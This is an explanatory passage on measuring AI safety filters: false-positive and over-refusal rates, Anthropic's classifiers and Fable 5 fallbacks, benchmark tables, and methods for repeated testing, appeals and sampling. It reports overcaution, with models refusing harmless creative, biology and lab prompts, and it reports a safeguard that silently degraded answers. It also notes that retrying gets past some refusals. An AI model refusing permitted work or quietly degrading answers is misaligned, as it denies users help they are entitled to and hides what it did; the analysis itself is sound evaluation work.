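Qi and colleagues' own filter wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the captions and missed about 2 percent of the reworded sexual prompts. They had trained it on prompts from the same collections, and it missed 5.5 percent on a separate collection. These results come from the filter's developers, but they suggest that a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

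People disagree about whether over-refusal is an unavoidable result of making models safer. In both OR-Bench and OVERT, the models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Moving a filter's cut-off always produces this trade-off. But the correlation describes the systems developers had built, and doesn't prove that a better one is impossible.

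### Anthropic's classifiers in use

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence about classifiers that guard against dangerous chemistry and biology. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A filter that a student would hardly notice could therefore block one in four of a research chemist's questions. Anthropic attributes the high rate mainly to the classifiers' limited capability, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks.

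*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measured the successor's refusals during the first week of real traffic. This avoids the artificiality of a benchmark, but some of the refused requests were presumably violations, so the refusal rate isn't a false positive rate. It still sets an upper limit on wrong refusals, because a filter that refuses 0.5 percent of all traffic can't wrongly refuse more than that.

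Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows why testers need to examine the whole product. Anthropic's system card reported that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. But users complained about the separate classifiers that screened requests to the model. When a classifier flagged a biology question, a less capable model answered it. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut these "fallbacks" by about 85 percent. Users could expect far fewer of them for questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. If the classifiers still catch as many dangerous requests as before, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary.

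Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the wrong interventions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the launch settings in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without the safeguards, so the realistic alternative to having about 5 percent of a user's queries fall back to the older model was using that model for all of them. This is a fair way to assess the harm of a wrong block, which is small when a good substitute answers. It is less persuasive for people who work mostly on flagged topics, since they get little use of the new model.

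Anthropic has continued to deliberately accept some wrong blocks. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and said the classifiers would still block some benign uses. This follows the cost rule, since each missed attack can do more harm when the model is more capable, so the right cut-off is lower.

### Other results from 2026

Rates of wrong refusal vary greatly across current models and tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gave models 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1 percent, while Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 refused none.

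*BioFirewall* (2026) used both toxin sequences and benign ones, which makes it a better test of discrimination.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and less than a fifth as many benign sequences. This is further evidence that safety doesn't require a fixed amount of over-refusal. Haiku's perfect score on benign sequences is worthless by itself, because the model didn't refuse any toxins either.

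Creative work still triggers obvious mistakes. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) asked current models to help design interactive stories. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Fable 5's safeguards blocked four harmless story prompts as dangerous cyber content. Other models declined a request about a character with a childhood fear of bananas because it involved making up facts, not because of safety. Telling the models that they were narrative designers inventing content solved that problem. If a tester counted all these failures as over-refusal, some would go to the wrong team.

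### Refusals that nobody sees

Software must detect refusals before it can count them. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates system blocks, which return an error or nothing, from refusals that the model writes. It detects written refusals by searching the first 20 characters of a response for phrases such as "I cannot". This takes little compute, and Cui's group found that a similar keyword search differed from GPT-4's judgments by only one or two percentage points on samples from two models. But the search misses substitutions, such as a generic man in a cape when the user asked for Dracula, or an invented opening when the user asked for a novel's real one.

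Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard of this sort. On June 10, Willison (2026) quoted the system card's statement that new interventions would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. He warned that users would never know. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect around 30 percent of their requests.

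After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired, in a statement that Willison reproduced. Flagged requests would now be passed openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and software using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

A fallback to another model can mislead testers even when it is disclosed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who overlooked the log could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

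A developer can test whether a safeguard makes answers worse by running the harmless prompt from each matched pair twice, once with the safeguard on and once with it off. Reviewers then compare the two answers without knowing which is which. If they consistently prefer the unfiltered answer, the safeguard is harming acceptable requests, even if the system never refuses one. For pictures, reviewers should check the details the user specified, such as a red hat, as well as the general subject.

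### Repeating the test

The same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Koenitz and colleagues got past some refusals by trying again, though Fable 5's cyber label persisted over several attempts. If a system refuses a harmless prompt 20 percent of the time, a single trial has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, compared with about 11 percent for ten independent trials.

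Repetition matters for harmful requests too. If its errors were independent, a filter that catches 85 percent of harmful requests would let at least one of five attempts through 56 percent of the time. Errors usually aren't independent, because a filter tends to make the same mistake on the same prompt. Testers should therefore report how many prompts failed at least once, as well as the average over all attempts.

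Small test sets can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. If a filter refuses none of 300 harmless prompts, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 9,900 wrong blocks in the opening example. XSTest has 25 safe prompts of each type, so one refusal changes that type's refusal rate by four percentage points.

### Reasons and appeals

A useful refusal message identifies the policy, shows whether the filter blocked the request or the output, and suggests a change that would help. "The picture resembled a character from a 1931 film; we can try a different design" helps the user revise the request much more than Sora's notice about third-party content does. The message can leave out the score and the exact trigger, which would mainly help people trying to evade the filter. Even a mistaken reason has some value, since the "cyber" label on Fable 5's refusals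 let Koenitz's group see at once that the classifier had misread a story.

An appeal should go to a person or a stronger model that can examine the output and the user's explanation, and developers should add the result to the test set. For example, if a reviewer reverses the refusal of a parody, the developer can add that prompt, paired with one requesting a plain copy of the same character.

A developer can't work out the error rate from appeals, because many people with a good case never complain. YouTube's dispute figures have the same limitation. The developer therefore also needs to review a random sample of blocks. In a sample of 400, the share of correct blocks will usually be within about five percentage points of the true share.

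Misses are harder to sample. The looser filter in the opening example allows 986,550 requests, of which 1,500 are violations, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain only one or two. Reviewers can find more by oversampling requests that scored just below the cut-off, then weighting the results to represent all allowed requests. They should still examine some low-scoring requests, because those will include any violations the classifier doesn't recognize at all.
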